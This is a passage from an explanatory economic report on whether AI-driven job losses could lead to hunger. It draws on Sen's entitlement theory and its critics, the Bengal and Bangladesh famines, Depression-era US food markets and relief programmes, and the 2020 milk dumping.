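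AI itself could cause the recession by disappointing investors. NPR cites a J.P. Morgan analysis in which 42 AI-related companies account for about two thirds of the rise in the S&P 500 since early 2024. AI-related companies have also borrowed hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres and power. If share prices fell, these companies would probably cut construction and staff, and shareholders would spend less. Bivens, of the Economic Policy Institute, thinks high share prices have supported US spending more than AI investment has, but are a more fragile source of support.

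Gabriel Chodorow-Reich and colleagues (2021) estimated that Americans spend about three cents more a year for each extra dollar of share wealth. At that rate, a $10 trillion fall in share wealth would reduce spending by about $300 billion a year, or just under 1% of US output, not counting any investment that companies cancelled. S&P Global (2025) modelled a more severe crash, in which the S&P 500 lost over half its value. In that scenario, the US lost more than 2.5 million jobs, about 1.5% of the labour force, but avoided a recession.

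Workers could lose their jobs to AI even if AI companies made little money. Fierce competition between those companies could hold down their profits and make AI cheaper for firms that wanted to replace staff. A downturn would slow this replacement by leaving firms with less to spend on AI. But it may slow firms that rent AI by the month less than past downturns slowed factories that had to buy machines, because renting takes little money up front.

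### Protections that did not exist in 1930

| | 1930 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Bank deposits | No federal insurance | Federal insurance up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank |
| Lost wages | No state unemployment insurance | Benefits in every state, for a limited time |
| Mortgages | Often due in full within about five years | Mostly fixed payments spread over decades |
| Losses on mortgages | Lenders bore most of them | Federally backed guarantees cover most home loans |
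| Money creation | Tied to gold | The Federal Reserve can create dollars freely |

Federal deposit insurance began in January 1934. Nine insured banks failed that year, whereas about 4,000 banks had suspended operations in 1933, though the weakest banks had already closed by the time insurance began. Customers with large deposits can still rush to withdraw them, as in March 2023, when customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in a day. Most of the bank's deposits were above the insured limit. State schemes give weaker protection to retirement savings held with life insurers, and they typically collect money from the surviving insurers only after one fails.

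Today's long mortgages let a displaced worker keep her house as long as she makes the monthly payments. In the early 1930s, a homeowner who had never missed a payment could lose the house because no bank would renew the loan.

When an insured bank fails, customers can usually use their money again within a few days, so they can keep buying groceries. In 1930 a family could lose its wages and its savings in the same month. Deposit insurance would now prevent the loss of savings, but it doesn't help a household that has already spent them.

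## Why people go hungry where food is available

A household that has spent its savings can still eat if someone will pay for its work or if it has a legal right to support. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), Amartya Sen explains how people can lose both while food is still on sale. He examines how each group gets its food and what could cut off its access, because a country's total food supply doesn't show who will starve.

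### Endowments and entitlements

Osmani (1993), in *The Entitlement Approach to Famine*, gives exact definitions of Sen's terms. A person's *endowment* is everything they legally own. It includes land, tools, animals and savings, but also skills, the capacity to work ("labour power") and membership of a community or state. Their *entitlement set* is every combination of goods and services that they could legally obtain by using that endowment. The *mapping* from one to the other has three parts:

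- Production: how much rice a farmer gets from his land and labour.
- Exchange: what wages and prices are, and whether anyone is hiring.
- Transfer: what the person can claim from the state by right.

If x is the endowment, E(x) is the entitlement set and F is the set of all combinations that include enough food, a person faces starvation when

E(x) ∩ F = ∅

People go hungry when none of the combinations of goods they could legally obtain includes enough food. This is an entitlement failure, and a famine occurs when large numbers of people suffer one at the same time. Charity doesn't count as an entitlement because nobody has a legal right to it, and theft doesn't count because it is illegal. Sen uses "entitlement" to describe the law, without implying that the law is fair. In Bengal in 1943, people died in front of well-stocked food shops, and the state enforced entitlements by protecting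 those shops.

The entitlement set depends only on the endowment and the three parts of the mapping, so it can fail in four ways. The first three examples below are Osmani's.

| What fails | How a fisherman who lives on rice could lose his food |
|---|---|
| Endowment | He loses his boat |
| Production | He has his boat but catches too little |
| Exchange | He catches as much as usual, but the price of fish falls against the price of rice |
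| Transfer | He has a right to relief in bad seasons, and the government withdraws it |

Two people who own equally little can face very different risks. A landless labourer works for a money wage, while a sharecropper farms someone else's land and keeps part of the crop. If a cyclone destroys part of every field, landowners may dismiss some labourers, while all the sharecroppers may stay on with less work and less to eat. If the price of rice doubles, the sharecropper can still eat his share of the crop. Sen points out in his 1985 lecture *Food, Economics and Entitlements* that the labourer has to make two exchanges before he can eat. He must sell his labour for a wage and then buy food with it, and either exchange can fail.

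### A labourer's monthly rice

For someone who sells one thing and buys food with the proceeds, the most food they can get is the amount they sell times its price, divided by the price of food. Adding a benefit gives

rice he can buy = (days worked × daily wage + benefit) ÷ price of rice

The table is for a hypothetical labourer who earns 8 a day and spends all of it on rice. His family needs 40 kg a month.

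| | Days worked | Price per kg | Benefit | Rice he can buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal month | 25 | 4 | 0 | 50 kg |
| Work becomes scarce | 15 | 4 | 0 | 30 kg |
| Rice also doubles in price | 15 | 8 | 0 | 15 kg |
| The state pays a benefit | 15 | 8 | 200 | 40 kg |

A benefit of 40 would have been enough before the price rose, but afterwards the labourer needs five times as much. A benefit fixed in money can therefore fail when food prices rise sharply. A rice ration would still provide the same amount of food. Even a labourer who kept all 25 days of work could buy only 25 kg at the higher price.

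Who qualifies for the benefit matters as well as its size. Sen notes that a person usually loses the right to unemployment benefit by taking a job. If the state paid 320 a month only to people with no work, an unemployed labourer could buy 40 kg at the higher price, while one with 15 days of work could buy only 15 kg.

### Bengal, 1943

Between 1942 and 1943 the same thing happened to farm labourers in Bengal, then a province of British India. Sen took wages from the log books of a farm and a dairy near Bolpur and compared them with local rice prices. The last column converts the amounts into kilograms.

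| | Rice price (rupees per seer, about 0.93 kg) | Daily wage (rupees) | Rice a day's wage bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1941 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 2.5 kg |
| November 1942 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.9 kg |
| February 1943 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.9 kg |
| May 1943 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.6 kg |
| August 1943 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.8 kg |
| January 1944 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 1.6 kg |

Between December 1941 and May 1943, wages rose by about a third, while the price of rice rose more than fivefold. There are few figures on employment, but Sen suspects that it fell, because the daily wage dropped in November 1942, when it would normally have risen.

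The official inquiry put the number of deaths at about 1.5 million. Sen thinks the inquiry's own method gives about 3 million, and the demographers Tim Dyson and Arup Maharatna later estimated about 2.1 million. Many of the victims died in epidemics of cholera, malaria and smallpox after the worst of the hunger had passed.

Sen calculates that Bengal had about 9% more grain per person in 1943, a famine year, than in 1941, when there was no famine. This figure includes rice and wheat, corrects the trade figures and allows for population growth. The total supply of rice for 1943, including imports and all harvests, was 13% above the 1941 supply and only about 5% below the average of the previous five years, although Bengal had lost some of its usual supply. Japan's conquest of Burma in early 1942 cut off rice imports, and that autumn a cyclone, floods and a fungus damaged the winter crop, which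 normally supplied almost three quarters of Bengal's rice. By official estimates, that crop was 17% smaller than the average of the previous four years.

Sen attributes the rise in prices first to the war. The government paid for military construction partly by printing money, and people with war-related jobs could pay more for rice. Traders and farmers then held back stocks, hoping prices would rise further. Other provinces had banned grain exports, so little grain came in to bring prices down. He calls this a "boom famine" because it occurred while the economy as a whole was expanding.

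Official policy protected Calcutta, the capital. Employers and the government supplied food to more than a million workers there and their dependants, often at subsidised prices. The countryside had no such scheme. As rural families ran out of money, they stopped paying for things other than food, and barbers lost customers much as firms do when other firms lay off staff. By the summer of 1943, the price of a haircut bought less than a fifth of the rice it had bought in December 1941. Fishermen had lost their larger boats in May 1942, when the army removed them from much of the river country so that invading Japanese forces couldn't use them.

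Transfers also failed, because the government never formally declared a famine. A declaration would have obliged it to provide relief and paid work under rules dating from 1883, and the governor of Bengal explained that he didn't have the food to supply the required rations.

### Bangladesh, 1974

Sen's case is stronger for the 1974 famine in Bangladesh, which covers much of the same territory. The country produced 11.8 million tons of rice that year, more than in any other year from 1971 to 1975. Wheat and imports brought the grain supply to about 450 grams per person per day, up from 434 in 1973. Harvests also rose in the three districts that researchers at the Bangladesh Institute of Development Studies identified as the famine districts, by 22% in Mymensingh, 17% in Rangpur and 10% in Sylhet.

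The Brahmaputra flooded repeatedly between late June and September 1974. Those are the busiest months for farm work, so labourers lost work at once, although the flooded crop wasn't due to be harvested until November. In one village, June to August normally provided more than a quarter of the year's days in the fields. No survey measured how many days labourers lost. Rice prices had already risen by nearly 70% between December 1973 and April 1974, before any flood, and by October they were three times their December level. Rural wages rose far less, so a day's wage in October bought 45% less rice than a year earlier. In Mymensingh it bought 70% less than in June, because the money wage fell by 31% while the price of rice more than doubled.

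Government relief kitchens fed 4.35 million people at their peak, over 6% of the population, but the government was short of grain to distribute. Grain imports in September and October were less than a fifth of those in the same months of 1973. The United States had threatened to cut off food aid because Bangladesh was selling jute to Cuba, and deliveries resumed only after Bangladesh stopped the trade. The official death toll was 26,000. Mohiuddin Alamgir, whose surveys Sen relies on, estimated about a million extra deaths between August 1974 and January 1975 and another half million in the following year.

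Surveys from both famines show who was hit hardest.

| | Bengal: families made destitute, January 1943 to May 1944 | Bangladesh: deaths per 1,000 people in surveyed villages during the famine |
|---|---|---|
| Fishermen | 9.6% | No figure |
| Transport workers | 6.0% | 100 |
| Farm labourers (Bengal), all wage labourers (Bangladesh) | 4.6% | 88 |
| Traders | 2.2% | 53 |
| Farmers, including sharecroppers in Bengal | 1.3% | 38 |

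People who had to sell labour or services to eat did much worse than people who grew rice, though the figure for transport workers in Bengal comes from a small sample. Many of the farmers who did go hungry in Bangladesh owned hardly any land. About 81% of the households at the relief kitchens had less than half an acre, compared with 33% of households in villages the institute surveyed.

Sen also tests whether the famine was worse in districts where wages had lost more of their value in rice. He calls the correlation of 0.32 significant, but with only 19 districts it could well be due to chance, so the differences between occupations are better evidence.

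### Whether there was really enough food

Many economists and historians reject Sen's account of Bengal. The agricultural economist Peter Bowbrick has argued against it since 1986. In *Toxic famine research and how it suppresses its critics* (2020), he estimates that the December 1942 crop was about 40% below a normal harvest. Since that crop provided 73% of the year's rice, the loss would equal about 29% of a normal year's output, compared with 12% on the figures Sen uses. Bowbrick also says the production statistics could be wrong by more than half. If so, a difference of 9% per person between 1941 and 1943 means very little, though the statistics can't prove a shortage either.

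He also argues, without relying on harvest figures, that if Bengal had as much rice as usual while millions of people went without, others must have been eating more. By his calculation, some groups would have had to eat two to six times their usual amount, which is implausible. Sen could answer that farmers and traders were storing the rice, but the economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda points out in *Eating People Is Wrong* (2015) that officials who searched for hoards in 1943 found little. Ó Gráda concludes that Bengal really was short of food, and that the authorities could have made up the shortfall but put the war first. Mark Tauger, another historian, found evidence in the records of rice research stations that the fungus did far more damage than the official crop estimates suggest.

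The critics have probably shown that the shortage in Bengal was larger than Sen believed. Osmani doesn't try to settle the matter, but he thinks one of the critics, Omkar Goswami, came closest to a convincing case.

The figures for Bangladesh have attracted less criticism. Elahi (2017), in *Amartya Sen, FAD and the 1974 Famine in Bangladesh*, objects that the new country had no central statistics office, that Sen's base year, 1971, was a year of war, and that annual figures can't show how much food there was in a particular month. The base year doesn't affect the comparison between 1973 and 1974, but the other two objections are reasonable. Food per person rose by only about 4%, which could easily be a measurement error. Annual totals also depend on which harvests they include. Sen notes that 1974 becomes a low point instead of a high one if its total includes the damaged crop harvested at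 the end of that year instead of the crop harvested before the year began. Nobody could have eaten the later crop during the famine, but traders who expected it to be poor had a reason to hold on to their rice.

The kind of relief that will work depends on how much food there is. Suppose 100 families each need 40 kg of rice a month. If their village has 4,000 kg and some families have no money, cash is enough to feed everyone. If it has 3,600 kg, the families could share it and all be a little hungry. If it has only 2,000 kg, everyone faces starvation however they divide it, and extra cash will mostly raise the price. Bowbrick fears that officials who follow Sen will hand out purchasing power when they should be importing food. Osmani replies that imports help in either case, since imported food can go straight to people who have lost the means to buy it, and that Sen recommended imports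 for Bengal.

### A framework and a claim about particular famines

Osmani thinks much of this quarrel comes from confusing a framework for finding out why people starved with the claim that a particular famine happened without a fall in the food supply. Evidence can refute that claim. The framework also covers bad harvests, because they affect people through their entitlements. A bad harvest leaves the farmer with less to eat, the labourer with less work and the town dweller with higher prices. Osmani cites the Chinese famine of 1959–61, in which food production fell dramatically, as one that the framework can explain. Sen objects to looking only at total food per person, which would miss a famine with other causes and can't explain why labourers die while landowners don't.

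But if any mass starvation counts as entitlement failure by definition, almost nothing could prove the framework wrong. Bowbrick compares it to a theory that famines occur when a "Famine Fairy" waves her wand. Vijay Joshi objected more mildly in a warm 1981 review of Sen's book in the London Review of Books. He thought the approach risked covering too much, and wanted to know which of the many influences on people's entitlements matter most.

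Sen's theory therefore can't by itself support a prediction that AI will cause hunger, but it gives analysts a list of things to check. Its most important point for displaced workers is that they may be unable to buy food when their industry collapses. This is also its least disputed point, and Bowbrick says economists knew it long before Sen.

### A displaced worker in a rich country

An office worker who loses her job to AI still has the same skills and hours to sell, so her endowment is intact on the day she is laid off. But employers will now pay little or nothing for them, which is an exchange failure. If she lives on her savings while she looks for work, her endowment shrinks too.

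People can go hungry even if the price of food doesn't change. If the labourer in the formula works no days, the food she can buy equals her benefit divided by the price of food. Without a benefit, she can buy none, however cheap food becomes. How much she can eat then depends on the benefits she is entitled to, unless relatives or charities help. A graduate who has never had a job may be worse off than she is, since unemployment insurance usually requires a record of past earnings.

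Sen briefly makes the same point about rich countries. He argues that they have no famines because their social security systems guarantee everyone a minimum, not because average incomes are high. Without social security, he writes, unemployment as high as it then was in Britain and the United States would bring "widespread starvation and possibly a famine". He offers no calculation, and the suggestion of famine looks too strong. In the early 1930s up to a quarter of American workers had no job and little public support, and many went hungry, but there was no famine.

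Sen also warns that his simple formula can mislead in an industrial economy, where people's finances are more complicated. For example, someone who pays the US household average for shelter, utilities and phone, about $1,880 a month, would have $120 of a $2,000 monthly benefit left for food and everything else. By Sen's definition, she hasn't suffered an entitlement failure, because she could give up her home and buy food. If she kept her home and skipped meals, surveys would still count her as food insecure. Hunger in a rich country is much more likely to take this form than the starvation Sen's definition describes.

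Rich countries depend on transfers more than Bengal did in one respect, because few households in an American or European city could live on food they grew themselves. Farmers and sharecroppers in Bengal could eat their own rice when what other people earned no longer bought enough. But Bengal also had more people who would have benefited from transfers and had no right to any. A call-centre worker in a poor country today may be in the same position if she loses her job to AI.

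The comparison with Sen's famines is weak in other ways. Inflation combined with war in Bengal, and with flooding in Bangladesh, made food several times more expensive just as people's work lost value. AI displacement on its own would lower the value of people's work but not raise food prices. An AI boom could in principle raise food prices, as the war boom did in Bengal, but rich households spend little of any extra income on food. They are more likely to outbid displaced workers for housing.

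Sen's other type, the "slump famine", is a closer match to AI-driven job loss. In 1973 a drought ruined farmers in the Ethiopian province of Wollo, leaving them with no money to buy food from elsewhere, and traders even moved some food out of the province. But Wollo's harvest had failed, and according to Osmani, later studies suggest that food was scarcer than Sen had thought. In his 1985 lecture, Sen lists a "sharp recessionary loss of employment" among the possible causes of famine, but none of the famines he studied in detail had that cause alone.

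In a rich country, the most direct risk is that the government payments people use to buy food fail to arrive. This happened to many Americans in November 2025, when a government shutdown interrupted the main US food benefit while supermarkets stayed fully stocked.

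## How falling demand reaches farms and food suppliers

When many households cut their food spending at once, supermarkets order less from wholesalers, wholesalers order less from processors, and processors offer farmers less for crops and animals. In the United States in the 1930s, farmers mostly kept producing and accepted lower prices, and people went hungry while food went unsold. If farmers instead responded by producing much less, even people with secure incomes could run short of food.

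### Why prices fall further than sales

Elasticities measure how strongly buyers and farmers respond to prices. A demand elasticity of −0.2 means that people buy 2% more food when its farm price falls by 10%. A supply elasticity of 0.1 means that farmers produce 1% less. Suppose households lose income and would buy 3% less food at the old price. The price has to fall until farmers produce only as much as people buy:

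change in price = −3% ÷ (0.1 + 0.2) = −10%

The lower price restores two of the three percentage points of lost sales, and farmers cut production by the remaining point. Their revenue falls by about 11%.

The elasticities of demand and supply are both small. People with secure incomes don't eat twice as much bread when wheat is half price. Raw ingredients are also only part of what shoppers pay for, so a large price fall on the farm becomes a small one in the shop. On the supply side, farmers can't switch crops mid-season, and idle land earns them nothing.

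Elasticity estimates vary, especially for supply. *Identifying Agricultural Demand and Supply Elasticities* (Berry, Roberts and Schlenker, 2012) puts the demand elasticity for calories at −0.05 and the supply elasticity at 0.11. Other economists think supply responds much more, with an elasticity between 0.5 and 1. The table shows what a 3% loss of demand does in each case.

| Demand elasticity | Supply elasticity | Farm price | Food produced |
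|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.1 | −10% | −1% |
| −0.05 | 0.11 | −19% | −2% |
| −0.2 | 0.5 | −4% | −2% |

The same arithmetic applies when demand rises. In *Identifying Supply and Demand Elasticities of Agricultural Commodities*, Roberts and Schlenker estimated that US rules diverting about 5% of the world's staple-crop calories into ethanol would raise food prices by about 30%. Dividing 5% by 0.16, the sum of the two elasticities in the table's second row, gives 31%.

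### When harvesting stops paying

Whether a farmer harvests a crop depends on the remaining costs, because the money spent growing it is gone either way. Suppose a crate of cabbages costs $4 to grow, $3 to pick and pack, and $2 to ship.

| Price per crate | Pick and ship this crop? | Plant again at this price? |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | Yes, it brings in $5 after picking and shipping | Yes, for a $1 profit |
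| $7 | Yes, it still brings in $2 | No, it would lose $2 |
| $4 | No, picking and shipping cost $5 | No |

The price can fall by half before this farmer leaves the cabbages in the field. Deliveries therefore change little at first and then stop abruptly.

Oscar Ameringer, a newspaper editor, described such cases to a congressional committee in February 1932. He had seen apples rotting in Oregon orchards, and people in Montana had told him about wheat that farmers hadn't bothered to cut. A sheep farmer told him about killing 3,000 sheep and throwing them into a canyon, because each one cost $1.10 to ship and would have sold for less than a dollar.

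Perishable foods reach this point first. A wheat farmer with a barn can store grain until the price improves, but a dairy farmer has to milk the cows every day and sell the milk or pour it away. In 1931, American farmers, traders and government agencies added about 7% of the year's farm output to their stocks, according to the US Department of Agriculture's *Supplement for 1961 to Consumption of Food in the United States* (1962).

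A farmer in debt can lose the farm even when its crop sells for more than the running costs. Suppose a farmer sells $100 of food, spends $50 on running costs and owes $25 in loan payments. If prices halve and he cuts his running costs to $40, he has $10 left to pay the $25. A neighbour with the same sales and costs but no loan has that $10 to live on and can eat what she grows. Lenders foreclosed on more than 200,000 US farms in 1933, according to the economic historian Lee Alston (1983). Foreclosure takes the farm from its owner, but the land can still be farmed, and the lender usually wants a new owner or tenant to keep working it.

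Small food shops are vulnerable because they keep little of each sale as profit. A shop that sells $100 of groceries might pay $72 for them and spend $26 on rent, wages and power, leaving $2. If its sales fall by 7% and those running costs stay the same, almost all of that profit disappears. A large chain can cover one shop's losses for a while, but an independent grocer in a neighbourhood where many people have lost their jobs may not be able to. When that grocer closes, people there have to travel further for food, even if the country has plenty.

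### The United States from 1929 to 1939

According to Encyclopedia.com's *Food 1929-1941*, unemployment rose from 3.2% in 1929 to about 25% in 1933 and stayed above 10% for the rest of the decade. In the USDA figures below, "marketing charges" are everything that processors, hauliers and shops added to the price of American farm food.

| | 1929 | 1933 | 1935 | 1939 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After-tax income per person | $682 | $364 | $459 | $538 |
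| Food spending per person | $160 | $86 | $107 | $120 |
| Retail food prices (1929 = 100) | 100 | 63 | 76 | 72 |
| Farmers' receipts from this food | $7.2bn | $3.6bn | $5.0bn | $5.2bn |
| Marketing charges | $9.9bn | $7.3bn | $7.6bn | $8.2bn |
| Food leaving farms or eaten there (1929 = 100) | 100 | 100 | 95 | 108 |
| Food eaten per person (1929 = 100) | 100 | 97 | 96 | 103 |
| Calories available per person per day | 3,500 | 3,320 | 3,230 | 3,380 |

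Americans spent 46% less on food per person in 1933 than in 1929 but ate only about 3% less. Farms supplied nearly as much food as before for about half the money. The price of a bushel of wheat fell from about $1.04 in 1929 to 38 cents in 1932.

Between 1929 and 1932, shoppers' spending on food from American farms fell by $6.5 billion. Farmers bore $3.8 billion, or 59%, of that loss, although they had started with only 42% of the money. Freight rates, rents and wages in the rest of the food chain fell more slowly. For bread and cereals, farmers' receipts for the grain and other ingredients fell by 62% but marketing charges fell by only 24%, so shoppers' spending fell by 33%. If the price of bread had fallen as far as the price of wheat, many more unemployed people could have afforded it.

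People changed what they bought more than how much they ate. Ice cream consumption fell from 10.7 pounds a person to 6.1 between 1929 and 1933, and egg consumption fell from 334 eggs to 296. Margarine sales also fell, probably because butter had become so cheap. Meat consumption rose slightly, from 131 pounds to 136. Food spending per person, adjusted for retail prices, fell by 15%, far more than the amount of food, so people were probably choosing cheaper kinds of food and cuts of meat.

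The 3% fall is an average across people who still had wages and people who didn't. If the whole reduction fell on a quarter of the population, those people ate about 12% less, and even less than that if cheap food led everyone else to eat more. The calorie figures also include food that people threw away.

Food supply shrank a little after 1933, but lost incomes weren't the main reason. Severe drought destroyed feed crops in 1934, and farmers sold off animals they couldn't feed. Meat consumption fell from 144 pounds a person in 1934 to 117 in 1935, partly because the government had been reducing the number of pigs. Retail food prices rose by 19% between 1933 and 1935, though millions of people were still out of work. If weak demand had caused the drop in supply, prices should have fallen.

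### Hunger, illness and deaths

Direct evidence on malnutrition is patchy. New York City's health department judged that about a fifth of the schoolchildren it examined in 1932 were malnourished, but doctors had no agreed way to measure malnutrition. A government survey in 1935 and 1936 rated roughly a third of American families' diets as poor. No comparable national survey exists for the 1920s, so nobody can say how much of this the Depression caused.

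Death rates in the United States didn't jump during the Great Depression, and life expectancy at birth rose by more than five years in the early 1930s. Tapia Granados and Diez Roux, in *Life and death during the Great Depression*, found that between 1920 and 1940 death rates for most age groups peaked in boom years and declined in recessions. Suicide was the exception, but it made up less than 2% of deaths. A team led by David Stuckler found that places with more bank suspensions had more suicides, fewer deaths in traffic accidents, and no clear difference in deaths from other causes. The team suggests that government relief and Prohibition helped prevent a crisis, according to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Great depression did not significantly improve life expectancy in the USA* (2011).

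Infants fared less well. In *Births, Deaths, and New Deal Relief during the Great Depression*, Fishback, Haines and Kantor (2005) report that infant mortality kept falling until 1932, rose slightly in 1933 and 1934, and stayed above its earlier trend for the rest of the decade. In the 114 cities they studied, relief spending per person, adjusted for prices, rose from $18 in 1932 to $48 in 1934, mostly because of President Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal programmes. Officials estimated each family's shortfall by comparing its income with a basic budget, but often paid less than that so they could help more families.

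Infant deaths fell by 11.7 per 1,000 births in the quarter of cities where relief rose most, compared with 10.3 in the quarter where it rose least. The difference is small, and the two middle quarters don't follow a steady trend. But the link between relief and fewer infant deaths remained when Fishback and colleagues accounted for differences between cities and for the government's tendency to send more money to places in trouble.

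The Depression may also have led to earlier deaths long afterward. In *Do Relief Programs Compensate for Longevity Losses from Recessions*, Jou and Morgan (2025) traced white, native-born Americans from the 1930 census to their deaths. People from the hardest-hit counties died younger, and the difference became substantial only after age 50. Studies of local death rates could miss this pattern if people left struggling areas and died elsewhere.

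More relief money went to counties where it could win votes, and Jou and Morgan used this difference to separate the effect of relief from that of the slump. An additional $164 a person over seven years, in 1967 dollars, lengthened lives by about 14 months on average. An earlier study they cite found a gain of only about one month when New Deal spending doubled, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Relief paid for rent and medicine as well as food, and neither study can isolate the effect of better meals.

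### Strikes and slaughtered pigs

Because demand for food responds little to price, farmers as a group can earn more by selling less. If they withheld 2% of their food and the demand elasticity was −0.2, the price would rise by about 10% and their revenue by about 8%. But each farmer would do best by selling everything while the others withheld some.

The Farmers' Holiday Association, which Milo Reno founded in May 1932, tried to solve this problem by force. Its members refused to sell, blocked the roads into Sioux City and Council Bluffs, Iowa, and dumped other farmers' produce. The following spring, farmers in Le Mars, Iowa, dragged a judge from his courtroom and put a noose around his neck because he wouldn't promise to stop approving foreclosures. The movement faded by 1934, after the government began paying farmers to produce less.

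Those payments were part of the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933. To raise pork prices that year, the government bought and slaughtered about six million pigs. The sociologist Janet Poppendieck describes the result in a 2020 essay for the CUNY Urban Food Policy Institute. Slaughterhouses couldn't remove the hair from pigs under 81 pounds, so they turned these pigs into "tankage", a slurry they normally dried for fertiliser. They soon ran out of room to dry and store it, and some Chicago processors dumped it in an old gravel pit, which stank and filled with flies. People across the country wrote to ask why families on relief couldn't have the meat.

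### From surplus food to food stamps

The government had given away surplus food before. Under President Herbert Hoover, the Federal Farm Board bought wheat and cotton to hold up prices. The policy failed and left the board with huge stocks. Congress debated for nearly two years before giving the Red Cross 70 million bushels of the wheat for people in need, as the historian David Hamilton recounts in a review of Poppendieck's book *Breadlines Knee-Deep in Wheat* (1986).

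After the pig slaughter, the Roosevelt administration set up the Federal Surplus Relief Corporation in October 1933. It bought pork, dairy products, fruit and vegetables that farmers couldn't sell profitably and sent them to local relief agencies. Farm groups disliked the use of tax revenue meant for farmers to fund it, food businesses feared losing customers, and social workers preferred to give people cash.

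In 1935 the programme moved from the federal relief agency to the Department of Agriculture. Poppendieck argues that from then on it mainly managed surpluses and supported farm incomes. Families received whatever farmers had too much of, which might not be what they needed. Nestle (2014), in *It's back at last*, agrees that this left hunger unsolved. Hamilton accepts much of this history but doubts that reformers could have won a far more generous programme, given the opposition Poppendieck herself describes.

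The food stamp plan, which began in Rochester, New York, in May 1939, used ordinary shops instead. A family on relief bought orange stamps for about as much as it normally spent on food, and could exchange them for any groceries. For every dollar of orange stamps, it also received 50 cents' worth of free blue stamps, which bought only foods the government had declared surplus. A family that normally spent $16 a month on food could now buy $24 worth. Having to buy orange stamps kept families from replacing their usual groceries with free ones, but it shut out people who had no cash.

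At its peak the plan reached about four million people. If each received 50 cents in blue stamps a week, the stamps added about $104 million a year, or roughly 0.5% of what Americans spent on food in 1941. With the elasticities in the first example, this extra spending would raise farm prices by less than 2%. The plan could therefore raise poor families' food budgets by half while doing little for the average farmer. It ended in 1943, when the war had used up the surpluses and put the unemployed to work.

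### Why farmers dumped milk in 2020

In April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, American farmers again poured away milk and left vegetables to rot while people queued at food banks. The Counter's *Food insecurity today echoes Great Depression-era levels of waste and hunger* was one of many reports to compare this with the 1930s. People queued largely because they had lost wages, but the dumping had a different cause.

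Restaurants and schools had closed within days. The plants that supplied them packed milk in small cartons or large bags, cheese in bulk and eggs as liquid, while shoppers wanted milk in gallon jugs, cheese in small packets and eggs by the dozen. Changing a packaging line takes new machines, containers and labels, as well as buyers for the product. Dairy Farmers of America, a large cooperative, estimated that farmers were dumping up to 3.7 million gallons of milk a day, around 5% of the country's output. Meanwhile, some shops were limiting how much milk each customer could buy.

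Separately, workers at large slaughterhouses fell ill and plants closed. At the worst point, about 40% fewer cattle and pigs went to slaughter than a year earlier (Jayson Lusk, Glynn Tonsor and Lee Schulz, 2021). Farmers had animals they couldn't sell, while meat became more expensive in shops.

The difference from the Depression is clearest in shop prices, which fell by more than a third between 1929 and 1933, as expected when customers have less money. In April 2020, US grocery prices rose by 2.6%, the largest monthly increase since 1974. Americans' total income also rose that month, because government payments more than replaced lost wages. Giving customers more money would have helped sell the apples in 1932, but it couldn't have saved the milk in 2020.

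### How today's food chain would cope with lost incomes

Job losses could cause a slower version of the 2020 switch from restaurants to groceries, because people who lose their wages cut back on eating out first. Meals away from home made up 13.4% of food spending in 1929 and 40.4% in 2001, according to the US Census Bureau's *Food Consumption Per Capita and Food Expenditures* (2003). Today they make up about two fifths of the average household's food budget. This gives households more to cut before they eat less, and it puts restaurants' workers and suppliers at the most risk. Food processors would have months or years to change their packaging instead of days, unless a financial crash caused most of the layoffs at once.

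Modern supermarkets hold little spare stock and reorder as they sell. Mass layoffs on their own would reduce demand gradually, which this system handles well because each order is simply a little smaller. Shelves can empty within days if deliveries stop, but that would require a failure in something like fuel, electricity, payments or transport.

Concentration among food processors is more worrying. Poppendieck says four companies control 80% of meat processing, and argues that a regional food chain would cope better with shocks. Large companies can survive a weak year more easily than small ones, so concentration may make sudden bankruptcies less likely. But if a large company closes one big plant to save money, nearby farmers may have no other buyer within reach. With fewer competitors, processors can also more easily pay farmers less without charging shoppers less, which would leave food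 as expensive as before for people who had lost their jobs.

Lower farm prices would help unemployed people less now than in the 1930s, even if companies passed on all the savings. Crop and livestock production accounts for only 5.8 cents of the American food dollar, so halving that amount would make food about 3% cheaper.

Exports help protect farmers from a slump in one country. Suppose the United States makes up a tenth of world demand for a staple crop and Americans buy 3% less. World demand then falls by only 0.3%, and Berry and colleagues' elasticities imply a price drop of about 2%. Exports protect producers of fresh milk and lettuce less because these foods are harder to ship. Exports would also help less if AI displaced workers in many countries at once.

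### Whether lost incomes could shrink the food supply

If demand stayed low for years, farmers would stop planting their worst land and food production would fall somewhat. Paying customers would still have enough food, because a shortage would raise prices and give farmers a reason to plant more. Supply would fall far enough to do damage only if something stopped farmers from responding to higher prices.

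Credit is the most likely weak point. Farmers pay for seed, fuel and fertiliser months before they sell a crop, and many borrow to do it. After the bank failures of the early 1930s, even financially sound farmers could struggle to get a loan. Americans used about half as much fertiliser in 1932 as in 1930, yet food output held up, partly because farmers had been using much of the fertiliser on cotton and tobacco. Grain yields depend far more on fertiliser today, so a similar cut would probably do more damage to food output.

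Prices could also fall far enough to make farmers everywhere abandon crops at once, but only if farms lost an enormous number of customers. The poorest fifth of US households accounts for about 11% of household spending on food. If all of that spending stopped and nobody else bought the food, the elasticities in the first example imply that farm prices would fall by around 37%. That would bankrupt many indebted farms, but the farmer in the cabbage example keeps harvesting until the price has fallen by 50%. Farms with thinner margins or higher picking costs would stop sooner, especially those that pick fruit and vegetables by hand.

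The United States had its worst unemployment during the Great Depression, when a quarter of workers were unemployed, but lost incomes didn't noticeably reduce the country's total food output. Russia in the 1990s is closer to an example of falling demand reducing food production. Its herds of cattle and pigs roughly halved over the decade as people could no longer afford as much meat. But farms also lost most of their state subsidies in those years, so falling incomes were not the only cause. Russians replaced some of the meat with bread and potatoes.

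## What happens to taxes, benefits and food aid when payrolls shrink

If shops have enough food, a household that has lost its wages and spent its savings depends mostly on transfers, such as benefits and food aid, to eat. Governments raise much of the money for transfers by taxing wages, so mass layoffs would cut their revenue just as more people claimed help.

### How much tax comes from work

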